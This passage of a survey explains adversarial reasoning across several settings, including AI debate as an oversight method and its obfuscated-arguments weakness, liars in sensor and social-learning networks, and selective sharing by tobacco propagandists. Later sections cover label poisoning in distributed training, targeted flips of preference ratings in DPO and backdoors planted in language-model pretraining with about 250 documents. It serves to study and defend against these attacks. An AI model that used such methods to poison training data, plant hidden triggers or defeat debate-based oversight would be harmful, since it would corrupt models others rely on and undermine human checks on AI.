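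The disputed claim can be about experimental results as well as calculations. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025), in *Refereed Learning*, consider a researcher who wants to know which of two AI models better predicts how proteins interact. Testing a single prediction may require an expensive laboratory experiment. Two advisers, one of them honest, report the experimental results for a sample of proteins. If they disagree about any of them, the researcher does one of the disputed experiments herself, instead of hundreds or thousands, and from then on believes the adviser who was right.

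This works because one exposed falsehood discredits everything else the adviser reported, so the honest adviser must never make a mistake. If honest advisers were wrong one time in ten, like the radio sensors, a single check would often expel the wrong adviser. The most precise version, which can separate two models that differ on very few cases, may also require the advisers to do an enormous amount of work. Canetti and colleagues prove that no general method can avoid this.

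### AI debate

People increasingly ask AI systems to do work that is too long or difficult to check in full. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and others proposed *AI debate*, a form of refereed dispute, for such work. One AI system defends an answer, another attacks it, and they keep narrowing the disagreement until a human judge can settle what remains. For example, if one system argues that a program works, the other might claim that one function fails on a certain input, and the judge might settle the dispute by looking up which version of a library is installed.

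The judge may need to read very little. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, analyse a form of cross-examination in which one debater writes out the result of every step and the other points to one step it considers wrong. The judge reads the pointer, the result of that step and the two values that went into it. If the work has about a million steps, each with a yes-or-no result, the judge reads 23 bits. The paper proves that for any problem debate can solve efficiently, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the problem's size.

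That proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find a mistake if there is one. Real debaters can't, which leads to the *obfuscated arguments problem*. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with prime numbers. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. It divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none contains a factor. A quick test shows the honest debater that the number isn't prime, so it knows that one of these claims is false. But to find out which one, it would have to factor the number, which no known method can do in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. The dishonest debater may not know where the flaw is either.

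Refereed delegation doesn't have this problem because the honest server has done the whole calculation and can recognize the first wrong step. In a debate, an honest participant may have good reason to reject a conclusion but be unable to find the error in the argument for it. Obfuscation arose without prompting in experiments that Beth Barnes reported in 2020.

In the 2025 protocol, the second debater gives a probability that each part of the argument is true, instead of having to find the flaw. The first debater must then identify a probability that is too high or too low. If one of 100 parts is false and nobody knows which, the second debater can give each part a 99% chance of being true. The first debater loses because it can't point to any serious error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest second debater can win on average with computing power comparable to its opponent's,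 as long as each argument has only a few parts. Three of them found and corrected an error in an earlier version of the proof.

The protocol also rejects honest, true arguments that depend on every part being right, because it accepts an argument only if small doubts about the parts add up to a small doubt about the conclusion.

### How fragile an argument may be

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) measure this fragility and show that it determines how much work a debate takes. In their example, an AI system called Alice claims that most of the published papers on a question support a certain assumption. Suppose there are 99 papers and she lists 66 as supporting it. If her conclusion is false, at least 17 of the 66 must be wrongly listed. Her opponent, Bob, then has at least a one-in-four chance of finding an error by picking one of the 66 at random.

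Now suppose Alice lists only 50 of the 99. A single wrong listing would overturn the majority, so Bob might have to check all 50. This argument has a sensitivity of 50, compared with about 4 for the first. Under the protocol, Bob can object that an argument is too sensitive, and if he is right, Alice loses. Otherwise, he picks one of her claims at random, with probabilities he can calculate from the argument's structure. Alice then has to defend that claim with another argument, and the process repeats until a human judge can decide.

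If the sensitivity is at most s at each of d levels, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/s^d. With s = 4 and three levels, that is one in 64 per debate, so 293 debates give him a 99% chance of catching Alice at least once. Checking everything could mean checking 99³ claims, or nearly a million. With s = 50, the chance per debate falls to one in 125,000.

The 2025 protocol's guarantee holds only on average over many questions, and the second debater's best strategy depends on what the first one does. Li and colleagues give a guarantee that holds for each question, and in their protocol each debater does best by being honest, whatever the other does. They also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it uses human judgement only by asking questions and reading the answers.

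This lower bound explains why debate still can't settle the prime-number argument. A claim that none of the ranges contains a factor is false if any one of them does, so its sensitivity equals the number of ranges, and s^d is as large as a complete search. A long mathematical proof is similarly fragile, since one bad step can ruin it, but cross-examination can handle such a proof if the honest side can check each step its opponent writes out. Debate fails when an argument is fragile and also has parts that nobody can evaluate. The theory also assumes that the judge's final answers are correct, so it offers no protection when she is wrong about the one small claim she has to decide.

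### Acting on evidence that others can't verify

Many questions about politics or war have no neutral party to settle them. The usual advice to non-experts is to defer to an accepted view, such as a court's ruling or a scientific consensus. Deferring helps a group act together, but it also gives liars a single target, because anyone who can change the accepted view can change what everyone does.

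Alternatively, people can rely more on local information, meaning what they or a few people they trust have seen for themselves. If someone sees Bob steal her wallet, she should watch her belongings when he is around, even if she can't convince anyone else he did it. She should also tell others what she saw, not just what she concluded, so that they can compare it with what they know. The shared view then needs a higher standard of evidence than private decisions do.

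In an online discussion of this proposal, Christiano asked whether there is a way for a group to form beliefs that works well for those who use it, whatever everyone else does. He conjectured that there probably is, even if 99% of people are adversaries who behave well until betrayal pays. With such adversaries, the group can't simply find out who is reasonable and then trust them. He excluded settings where the adversaries can use force, since no way of forming beliefs protects people from violence.

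His 2016 theorem makes the conjecture plausible where people make many similar decisions and see the results. His 2014 bound shows how much harm a 99% hostile majority can do when the evidence is weaker. Neither result covers claims that people can't test against their own experience.

One objection in the discussion was that people couldn't follow such a procedure. Nearly everyone who argues about the war in Syria takes for granted that Syria exists, that its cities are where the maps show them and that an armed conflict took place there. Hardly anyone has examined the evidence for these beliefs, and examining all of them would leave no time for anything else. Someone who seriously doubted them might also find it hard to talk to other people.

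Christiano replied that people can treat a belief as provisional without feeling doubtful about it. They could occasionally re-examine a few randomly chosen assumptions, and reconsider one when somebody gives a reason to think that it is wrong and that a lot depends on it. He compared this to sending secret messages over an untrustworthy network, a problem with a good solution that took a lot of work to find. He also acknowledged that a simpler rule, believing whatever no credible person disputes, would be easy to sabotage because an adversary can dispute true claims without losing credibility.

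The discussion also noted that evidence is hardest for any such procedure to use when the important facts are scattered among people who each saw something that nobody else can verify. The witness to the theft can protect her own belongings, but the rest of the group can't tell her report from a false accusation. In economics, people mostly argue from public data and from reasoning that others can follow, so they don't need to trust one another very much.

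## Liars in networks where beliefs spread from neighbour to neighbour

The witness to the theft may convince a few friends, who may convince friends of their own. Many human beliefs spread this way, and so do estimates in sensor networks that have no fusion centre to collect all the reports. Each participant hears only from its *neighbours*, the participants with a direct link to it, and repeatedly mixes their beliefs with its own. A liar can influence participants it has no contact with, because honest neighbours pass its influence on.

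### One participant who never moves

In the simplest version, the DeGroot model, every participant starts with a number and no new evidence arrives. In each round, participants replace their numbers with weighted averages:

new xᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼxⱼ.

Here xⱼ is participant j's current number, and wᵢⱼ is the weight that participant i gives it. Each participant's weights add up to 1.

Suppose three thermometers, A, B and C, start at 20, 22 and 30 degrees. A and B give all three equal weight. C is a fixed-claim liar that reports 30 in every round.

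| Round | A | B | C (liar) | Each thermometer, if C's 30 was an honest mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 22 | 30 | 20, 22 and 30 |
| 1 | 24 | 24 | 30 | 24 |
| 2 | 26 | 26 | 30 | 24 |
| 3 | 27.3 | 27.3 | 30 | 24 |
| 4 | 28.2 | 28.2 | 30 | 24 |
| 10 | 29.8 | 29.8 | 30 | 24 |

After the first round, A and B close a third of the remaining gap each time, so they end up at 30. If C had misread the temperature and then averaged like the others, all three would have stayed at 24. A larger group would dilute C's honest mistake further, but it would only slow the move towards 30 if C lied. With 999 honest thermometers and one liar, the gap halves about every 693 rounds, and the group still ends up at 30.

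A noisy neighbour does much less harm. Suppose C sends a fresh reading in each round that is randomly too high or too low, with a typical error of 10 degrees. A and B's estimates then centre on the true temperature, with a typical error of about 4.5 degrees, because C's errors partly cancel.

C can keep its number fixed without breaking any rule, because participants in the model may choose whom to trust. In the formula, C gives its own number a weight of 1. *Opinion Dynamics with Random Actions and a Stubborn Agent* (2019) describes such a participant as one with only outgoing links, since nothing it hears affects it.

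If several participants never change their opinions, and their influence reaches everyone else, those opinions alone determine what the others end up believing. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) gives an example in which a participant between two who never change settles halfway between their opinions. An honest participant who sticks to a true reading can therefore limit the damage a liar does, but their neighbours can't tell which of the two is lying.

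### When fresh evidence keeps arriving

A steady supply of new evidence might seem to solve the problem, since the liar would have to compete with it. In *log-linear social learning*, each participant holds a probability for every possible answer and takes two steps in each round:

1. It observes a new signal and updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule.
2. It takes a weighted geometric mean of its own and its neighbours' updated probabilities, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

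With two possible answers, the process is easier to follow in *log-odds*, the logarithm of one answer's probability divided by the other's. The first step adds a number that measures the strength of the new signal, and the second takes an ordinary weighted average. Suppose a channel stays busy and radio sensors are right with probability 0.8. A "busy" signal adds ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, to a sensor's log-odds for "busy", and an "idle" signal subtracts the same amount, so an honest sensor adds 0.83 per round on average. If every sensor is honest, they all become certain that the channel is busy.

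Ntemos, Bordignon and colleagues studied liars who interfere only with the first step in *Social Learning Under Inferential Attacks* (2020). These liars don't know the true answer. They interpret their signals using false probabilities for each signal under each answer, then average with their neighbours as the rule requires. The researchers extended the analysis in *Deception in Social Learning* (2021).

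Let θ* be the true answer and θ the false one. L_k(s|θ) is the probability that participant k observes signal s if θ is true, and M_k is the false version that a liar uses instead. The *centrality* u_k is participant k's long-run share of influence over the network, and E is the average over the signals that really occur. Everyone becomes certain of the false answer if

Σ u_k E[ln(L_k(s|θ*)/L_k(s|θ))] < Σ u_k E[ln(M_k(s|θ)/M_k(s|θ*))],

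where the left-hand sum covers honest participants and the right-hand sum covers liars.

The left side is the average evidence for the truth that honest participants add in each round, weighted by their influence. The right side is the average false evidence that the liars add, weighted in the same way. If the left side is larger, everyone becomes certain of the truth. If the right side is larger, waiting longer doesn't help, because each round makes participants more confident of the falsehood.

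If all sensors are equally accurate and influential, liars who only invert their signals need to be more than half the group to win, as in a majority vote. But liars can also exaggerate the strength of their evidence, because the rule includes no check on it. One liar can overpower 19 honest sensors that are right 80% of the time if it inverts its signals and treats each as having less than about one chance in 275 billion of being wrong.

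A well-placed liar needs to exaggerate the accuracy of its signals much less. Suppose ten sensors are each linked only to a central hub, and every participant gives equal weight to itself and each of its neighbours. The hub then has 35% of the influence, and each of the others has about 6%. If all signals are right 80% of the time, a liar at the hub can mislead the network by treating its inverted signals as 93% accurate. A liar at any other sensor would have to treat its inverted signals as having a chance of error below about one in 540 million.

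Ntemos and colleagues prove that one liar can always find false figures that mislead the network, whichever answer is true, provided its signals carry some information and it knows how much evidence the honest participants collect. A liar whose signals carry no information can't mislead the network in both cases. If it always pushes towards "busy", for example, it helps whenever the channel really is busy. The researchers also derive a strategy for liars who know nothing about the rest of the network. They summarize it as "inflate confidence towards the least likely state", but it doesn't always work.

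### Discarding the most extreme neighbours

These attacks assume a network without defences. The liar's exaggeration suggests one, because a participant can ignore neighbours whose beliefs are far from everyone else's. Su and Vaidya (2016), in *Defending Non-Bayesian Learning against Adversarial Attacks*, in effect have each honest participant calculate a trimmed mean. If the network contains at most t liars, each honest participant does the following in every round:

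1. It collects its neighbours' log-odds.
2. It sorts them and discards the t highest and t lowest.
3. It averages the rest with its own log-odds.
4. It adds the evidence from all the signals it has observed so far.

When there are more than two possible answers, the algorithm repeats these steps for each pair. Su and Vaidya first tried a method that handled all the answers together, but it took far more computation and needed a better-connected network as the number of answers grew.

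The filter can also discard honest neighbours, so the network needs spare links. Suppose two groups of ten people talk among themselves, but each person has only one contact in the other group. If the groups disagree, each person hears the most extreme opinion from that contact. With t = 1, everyone discards that opinion, and the two groups may never influence each other.

The test of whether a network has enough links is to remove the liars and then up to t further incoming links from each honest participant. Whichever links are removed, exactly one group must remain whose members can all reach one another, directly or through others, and hear from nobody outside the group. That group's signals, taken together, must also distinguish the true answer from every false one. Su and Vaidya prove that if this condition holds, every honest participant becomes certain of the truth with probability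 1. If it fails, no method that works by bringing honest participants to a consensus can guarantee this.

### Letting disbelief spread

Mitra, Richards and Sundaram (2019), in *A New Approach to Distributed Hypothesis Testing and Non-Bayesian Learning*, replace averaging with a minimum. Here t is the largest number of liars among any one honest participant's neighbours, so the whole network may contain many more liars if they are spread out. Each honest participant keeps a private set of probabilities, based only on its own signals, and a public set, which it sends to its neighbours. In each round it does the following for every possible answer:

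1. It updates its private probability with its new signal.
2. If it has at least 2t + 1 neighbours, it sorts their public probabilities for that answer and discards the t highest and t lowest.
3. It takes the lowest of the remaining probabilities and its own private one.

Finally, it rescales these minimums so that they add up to 1, which gives its new public probabilities. A participant with fewer than 2t + 1 neighbours ignores them all and relies on its own signals.

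Taking the minimum works because, for each false answer, someone has the evidence to rule it out, and that person's low probability then spreads through the network. Without the filter, a single liar could rule out the true answer by giving it a probability near zero. The filter prevents this because, as with a trimmed mean, the values it keeps lie within the range of the honest reports.

The network condition applies to the participants whose own signals can't distinguish a given pair of answers. Every possible group of them must include someone with at least 2t + 1 neighbours outside that group. For example, suppose t = 1, and A, B and C can tell a busy channel from an idle one, but D and E can't. D can learn the answer by listening to A, B and C, and E can then learn it from A, B and D. If E heard only from D, it would ignore D and couldn't learn the answer.

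Mitra and colleagues prove that, under this condition, all honest participants become certain of the truth with probability 1, even if the liars know everything about the system and tell different neighbours different things. Liars can always shift a single trimmed mean a little, but here their effect eventually disappears because new evidence keeps accumulating.

But the filter slows learning. Without liars or a filter, every participant eventually rejects a false answer at least as fast as the best-informed participant could alone. With the filter, the guaranteed speed is only that of the least-informed honest participant who can reject the answer at all. If some participants can't distinguish two answers, at least 2t + 1 others must be able to, so a lone expert, like the engineer who found the cracked valve, can't convince the network.

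In a simulation with nine participants and three possible answers, only three participants could tell the first answer from the second. From the 20th round on, a liar gave the true answer a probability of 0.1 and each false answer 0.45. An honest participant that couldn't tell the first two answers apart by itself still learned the truth with the filter. It never recovered under two averaging rules without a filter, one of which was log-linear.

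### Misleading people with true results

Some participants mislead others without submitting a false report. In 1954 a research committee set up by US tobacco companies sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasized research favourable to the industry. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models how well this strategy can work.

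In their model, scientists compare an old treatment that works half the time with a new one that is slightly better. The scientists know only that the new one is either slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, those who favour the new treatment test it and share every result with their neighbours in the network. All the scientists then update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

Policymakers, who do no research, begin by doubting the new treatment and then update their beliefs on everything they hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist. The propagandist sees every study and passes on only those in which the new treatment did worse than the old one. All these studies are genuine, and the propagandist has no influence on the scientists.

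Weatherall and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings. Under many settings, the scientists reached the correct conclusion while the policymakers became almost certain of the opposite.

A calculation with typical values shows why. Suppose the new treatment works 55% of the time, the alternative hypothesis is that it works 45% of the time, and 20 scientists each test it on ten patients. By chance, about 26% of studies will have fewer than five successes, so the propagandist has about five studies to share each round. A policymaker also hears directly from five of the scientists.

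In a typical round, the five scientists' results multiply her odds that the new treatment is better by about 2.7. The propagandist's studies divide them by about 24, so overall they fall to about a ninth of their previous value. Some of those studies reach her twice, but her odds would still fall to about a quarter if she counted each one only once. Her belief would move towards the truth only if she heard directly from at least 16 of the 20 scientists, or nine if she ignored duplicates.

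Larger studies give the propagandist fewer misleading results to share. With 100 patients per study, only about 13% of studies would be misleading, and with 1,000, fewer than 0.1%. Adding more scientists doesn't necessarily help, because if policymakers still listen to the same number, the extra studies mainly give the propagandist more misleading results to choose from. A long scientific debate can also help the propagandist by allowing more time to share those results.

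The propagandist can also run studies and publish only the favourable ones. This works best when each study is as small as possible. With 1,000 patients, the propagandist could run 1,000 one-patient studies and publish the about 450 in which the new treatment failed. But sharing other people's results is cheaper and often more effective, especially when there are many scientists and the question is difficult.

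Even a well-meaning journalist can slow learning. In another version of the model, a journalist tried to be balanced by reporting one study on each side in every round. Policymakers still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly than if the journalist had picked two studies at random.

The model shows that selective sharing can mislead people who reason carefully, but it can't measure how much the strategy delayed action on smoking. Weatherall and colleagues rely on historical research for evidence that the strategy mattered.

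### Why filters miss selective sharing

Filters against extreme reports don't solve this problem, because a quarter of the honest studies in the example look just like the selected ones. Discarding the highest and lowest results, or taking the median, doesn't restore the balance either, because about half of the studies that the policymaker receives come from the propagandist, and all of those point the same way.

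Checking each study for accuracy does not expose propagandists either, because every result they share is real and their accuracy record would be perfect. The tobacco industry also supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose research correctly showed that asbestos causes lung cancer. His findings helped the industry by drawing attention to causes other than smoking.

Comparing sources may work better than comparing individual studies. If one source's results are consistently less favourable than everyone else's, that suggests the source is selecting which results to report. But propagandists may pose as independent scientists, and some are respected scientists themselves.

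A policymaker who knows how the propagandist chooses studies can also learn from how many arrive. Suppose the propagandist shares every study with fewer than five successes. If the new treatment worked only 45% of the time, about ten of the 20 studies would qualify, so if only five arrive, the treatment is probably better than the old one. An inverting liar's reports also become useful once the policy is known, but here the policymaker must also know how many studies there were.

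Weatherall and colleagues suggest that policymakers might adjust their reasoning to account for filtered evidence, but leave the details to future work. They also warn that some seemingly reasonable ways of discounting unreliable sources can permanently polarize a community.

Moldoveanu and Baum (2026), in *Adversarial Social Epistemology for Assemblies of Humans and Large Language Models*, propose a broader framework for studying such abuses of trust. They point out that public claims rest on chains of testimony, inference and institutional approval that most listeners take on trust. People can exploit that trust by omitting information or leaving a claim vague, as well as by inventing facts. Moldoveanu and Baum argue that familiar accounts of echo chambers and the spread of misinformation don't explain this adequately, and they outline a way to audit the chain of reasoning behind a claim.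 An audit of the tobacco pamphlet would have to cover how the committee chose the studies as well as whether each one was sound.

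## False training data compared with arbitrary attacks on model training

Auditing one pamphlet is manageable, but a machine-learning model may learn from data that thousands of people supply, and nobody can check most of it. Training adjusts the model's *parameters*, the numbers that determine its answers, until those answers fit the data. Hospitals or phone users who don't want to hand over their data can still train a model together. In *distributed training*, a server and n workers repeat three steps:

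1. The server sends every worker the current model.
2. Each worker uses its own data to compute a *gradient*, a list of numbers that shows how to adjust each parameter so that the model fits those data better.
3. The server combines the gradients, usually by taking their mean, and adjusts the model slightly in that direction.

Each worker reports a gradient. A Byzantine worker can send arbitrary numbers, but a worker with falsely labelled data computes its gradient exactly as instructed, so checking the computation would reveal no error. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, call this *label poisoning*. By their definition, such a worker lies consistently. For example, hackers with accounts on an organization's email system might mark spam as legitimate to weaken the spam filter that all users train together.

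### How a median can ignore an honest worker

Suppose five workers are training a model to read handwritten digits, and one parameter matters only for recognizing sevens. Three honest workers have no sevens and send 0 for this parameter. A fourth, also honest, has all the sevens and sends 4. The fifth has mislabelled its data and sends −2.

The mean of the four honest gradients is 1. The mean of all five is 0.4, which is too low but has the right sign. The median and the 1-trimmed mean are both 0, so under either rule the parameter never moves and the model doesn't learn to read sevens. The median would still be safer against a Byzantine worker, because one extreme gradient can move the mean without limit.

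If a fraction β of the workers are liars, the mean differs from the honest workers' average gradient by β times the distance between that average and the liars' average. In the example, the error is 0.2 × 3, or 0.6. The mean is therefore a reasonable choice if something limits how far a liar's gradient can be from the honest average.

Peng and colleagues use two distances to turn this into a theorem. A is the largest distance between a liar's gradient and the honest average, and ξ is the largest distance between any honest worker's gradient and that average. (Both are 3 in the example.) They measure error by the squared length of the gradient that remains on the honest workers' data after long training, which is zero if no small adjustment would improve the model. Leaving out constant factors, the error bounds are:

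- β²A² for the mean
- β²ξ²/(1 − 2β)² for the trimmed mean
- β² × (the smaller of A² and ξ²) as the least that any method can guarantee if it doesn't know which workers are honest.

The last bound comes from another pair of situations that look identical to the server but differ in which workers are honest. When A is at most about as large as ξ, the mean matches this bound for any share of liars. The trimmed mean's extra factor is 1.6 when 10% of workers lie and 25 when 40% do.

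The theorem also assumes that the loss (how badly the model fits the data) changes smoothly with the parameters, and that gradients computed from random samples of a worker's data don't vary too much. The limit on A is realistic for false labels. In softmax regression, a standard method of classification, the gradient from one data point is at most twice as long as the vector of numbers that describes the point, whatever label it has. ξ reaches a similar size when honest workers' data are as different as possible, with each worker holding examples of only one class.

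### Experiments with mislabelled digits

Peng and colleagues tested this with ten workers, one of whom changed the label of each digit d to 9 − d, so that a 7 became a 2. The table shows how accurately small neural networks classified handwritten digits after training. LFighter, a defence designed for false labels, sorts the gradients into clusters and discards the smaller, denser clusters as suspicious.

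| Honest workers' data | False labels at the tenth worker | Mean | Trimmed mean | LFighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly alike | none | 94.4% | 94.3% | 94.2% |
| Nearly alike | all | 94.2% | 93.7% | 94.4% |
| Quite different | none | 94.1% | 91.3% | 91.7% |
| Quite different | all | 83.3% | 80.5% | 94.5% |
| Extremely different | none | 94.6% | 80.1% | 86.8% |
| Extremely different | all | 85.1% | 72.6% | 81.6% |

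When the workers' data differed extremely, the trimmed mean lost more accuracy from discarding honest gradients than from the liar. Its accuracy was only 80.1% even when nobody lied. The mean did best in that setting, and generally also in other tests with two or three liars among the ten workers.

The mean does less well in the middle rows. When workers' data were quite different and a liar changed every label, LFighter beat the mean by 11 percentage points. Peng and colleagues recommend the mean when honest workers' data are different enough, or when false labels shift a gradient no further than those differences do. This advice is hard to apply if a designer can't measure either quantity.

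### Reproducing any gradient attack with false data

The advantage of the mean disappears if liars can produce extreme gradients without breaking the rules. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved that they can in *personalised federated learning*. In this kind of training, each user has a personal model, and a global model links them. A phone keyboard, for example, might learn each owner's vocabulary and use the global model to help people who have typed very little. Training looks for the models that minimize

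Σ L(θᵢ, Dᵢ) + Σ R(g, θᵢ).

Here θᵢ is user i's model, Dᵢ is that user's data and g is the global model. L measures how badly the personal model fits the user's data, and R is a penalty that grows as the personal model moves away from the global one. Each user's gradient pulls g towards that user's own model.

Suppose a user could steer the global model to some target by sending false gradients that settle down over time. The theorem states that the same user can bring the model as close to the target as they like by supplying a false dataset and obeying every instruction. The proof turns one attack into the other:

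1. Take the gradient on which the attack settles, and find a personal model that would produce it.
2. Make up a dataset by answering questions as that personal model would.
3. Supply enough of these data. The system is built to learn each user's preferred model from enough examples, so it learns the false one, which then produces the required gradient.

If the penalty is the squared distance between the global model and each personal model, the global model is the average of the personal ones. Suppose four honest users have enough data to keep their models at 0, and a fifth wants the global model at 2. The fifth user needs a personal model at 10, because (0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 10)/5 = 2. The user gets one by supplying the answers that such a model would give.

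The proof requires a *convex* loss, one with no separate valleys where training could get stuck. Linear and logistic regression meet this condition, but the large neural networks behind current AI systems don't. The system must also learn any user's preferred model, given enough data. Farhadkhani and colleagues consider this desirable because honest users would otherwise have little reason to take part.

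The liar can also defend the false dataset as a sincere opinion. Honest users will disagree when they teach a moderation system which words are abusive, and Farhadkhani and colleagues warn that discarding outliers could remove minority views.

Their remedy is to change the penalty so that it grows roughly with the distance between the models instead of its square. Each user's pull on the global model then has a fixed maximum, however far away that user's model is. False data and false gradients are still equally powerful, but neither can move the global model arbitrarily far. In experiments, the original penalty allowed a liar to do severe damage with very few data points, and the new one prevented arbitrary manipulation.

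### Whether Byzantine defences are excessive

Engineers sometimes object that trusted machines won't send arbitrary gradients, so defences against Byzantine workers are more than they need. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, tested this objection mathematically. They calculated the smallest error that standard training methods can guarantee when a fraction β of the workers have entirely false data. They then calculated the error of a method based on the trimmed mean when the same share of workers are Byzantine. Apart from constant factors, both are

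βζ²/μ,

where ζ² is the average squared distance between the honest workers' gradients and their mean, and μ describes how steeply the loss rises away from the best model. The proof covers some losses that aren't convex, but still not neural networks in general. Within those limits, a designer who knows that liars will only falsify data can't obtain a much better guarantee than one who prepares for anything.

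Liars can do different things in the two papers, which is why this result seems to contradict the finding that the mean is more robust. Peng and colleagues study liars who keep their real data points and change only the labels, which limits A. In the 2024 paper, liars can also invent data points, so A has no limit and one worker can ruin the mean, though not the trimmed mean.

The lower limits in the two papers are compatible. ξ depends on the most unusual honest worker, while ζ averages over all of them. If a fraction β of the honest workers share the same unusual data and the rest are alike, ξ² is roughly ζ²/β, so the limit β²ξ² is roughly the same as βζ².

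Farhadkhani and colleagues also compared false data spread among all workers with false data concentrated in a few. When 10% of every worker's data points are false, the error depends on how much the points vary within one worker's data, whereas when 10% of the workers have only false data, it depends on how much workers differ from one another. In practice workers often differ a great deal, and concentrated false data then does more harm.

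### False preference ratings

Chatbot developers commonly show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. Some then train a *reward model* to predict these ratings, and train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly to be more likely to give the preferred answers. Raters don't send gradients in either method, so a dishonest rater can only submit false ratings.

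Moderate random error does little harm. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 were right 80.4% of the time on a standard test when 25% of the training labels were random, close to the result with clean labels. When all the labels were random, they were right 53.2% of the time, about the same as guessing. Systematically shifting the ratings made little difference, presumably because two answers that both gain a point keep their order.

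An error that consistently favours one kind of answer is harder to remove. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers honest raters whose working conditions affect their judgement in similar ways. Such a bias might raise the chance that they prefer one type of answer from 50% to 53%. The effect on any one comparison is small, but if it recurs across a whole class of questions, the reward model learns to score that type of answer higher, and training then pushes the chatbot to produce more of it. Collecting more ratings from people with the same bias won't fix this.

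The harm from a bloc of false raters therefore depends on which comparisons they falsify. Suppose a company collects 100 ratings on each of ten subjects, honest raters always agree, and the bloc gives 300 of the ratings, all reversed. If the company assigns comparisons to raters at random, each subject gets about 70 true ratings and 30 false ones, and the majority is right on all ten. If the bloc can choose what to rate, it can supply every rating on three subjects and reverse the result on each.

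Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, measured how much it matters which comparisons are reversed. They took 160,000 comparisons of answers from Reddit and reversed 30% of them in three ways. In the first, they chose the comparisons at random, in the second they chose those that could affect training most, and in the third an algorithm chose a set that would together push the model towards a particular false target.

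The table shows how far each trained model's choices among 100 candidate answers were from those of a model trained on the true ratings. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare probabilities. Zero means the two models' choices were identical.

| Training method | No false ratings | Random | Highest impact | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
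| Correction for random errors | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trimming | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trimming and a penalty for moving far | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| WDPO, designed for changes in who is rating | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Under plain DPO, targeted reversals did seven times as much damage as the same number of random ones. The correction for random errors cut the damage from random reversals by three-quarters, but it made the damage from targeted ones almost four times worse.

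In the example with ten subjects, random reversals at a 30% rate shrink the margin on each subject from 100 to about 40. The correction multiplies the effect of every label by 1/(1 − 2 × 0.3), or 2.5, which restores the margin to 100. If the bloc has reversed every label on three subjects, their margins are −100, and the correction turns them into −250.

The trimming method removes the 30% of comparisons that could do the most damage if false, without trying to identify the false ones. It was very effective when the attacker reversed exactly those comparisons. In the targeted attack, the removed comparisons included only 42% of the false ratings, and trimming did slightly worse than no defence. Adding a penalty for moving far from the starting model helped, and WDPO, which also discourages large movements, did slightly better. But these two methods kept the model well away from the honest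 result even when nobody lied.

Yang and colleagues call the 30% rate a severe stress test. Their main experiments also used a much simpler model than a chatbot, and they let the attacker pick any comparison in the dataset, which is more power than most groups of raters would have. In smaller tests with 5% false ratings, the methods with a penalty did more harm than the attack.

Full language models show a similar pattern. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on ratings that contained either random reversals or reversals that favoured shorter answers. When at least 20% of the ratings were reversed to favour shorter answers, an established method for handling noisy ratings did worse than plain DPO. Their own method did better. It makes a small change to the model in the direction that most weakens its preferences in the current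 batch of comparisons, then gives less weight to the comparisons whose preferences weaken most. False ratings were common among these comparisons, although the method doesn't try to detect lies.

Much smaller shares can be enough for narrower aims. *SAFER* (2025) cites experiments in which 0.5% false preference data planted a hidden behaviour in a model, and others in which reversing 0.3% of the ratings manipulated one. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes tests by the PoisonBench project in which the effect of false data grew with the logarithm of its share. Under that pattern, raising the share from 0.1% to 1% adds as much to the effect as raising it from 1% to 10%.

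Raters who want the chatbot to share their views also have a reason to exaggerate. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the usual training methods in effect combine ratings by the *Borda count*, a voting rule that gives an option one point for each option ranked below it on each ballot. Voters can help their favourite under this rule by ranking its strongest rival last, even if they think the rival is good. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests using rules that are harder to manipulate, asking raters for more detail and modelling their disagreements instead of averaging them out.

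### When 250 documents are enough

Before any rating takes place, developers train a language model on text that comes mostly from the public web, a stage called *pretraining*. Anyone can publish on the web, so an attacker can use false documents to plant a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular phrase, called the trigger. In earlier experiments, researchers had assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, larger models would be harder to attack, because developers train them on more text and the attacker would need more false documents.

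Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the share of training data that is false hardly affects whether an attack works. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 false documents to the training data to make the models produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

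The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Reaching 0.1% would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

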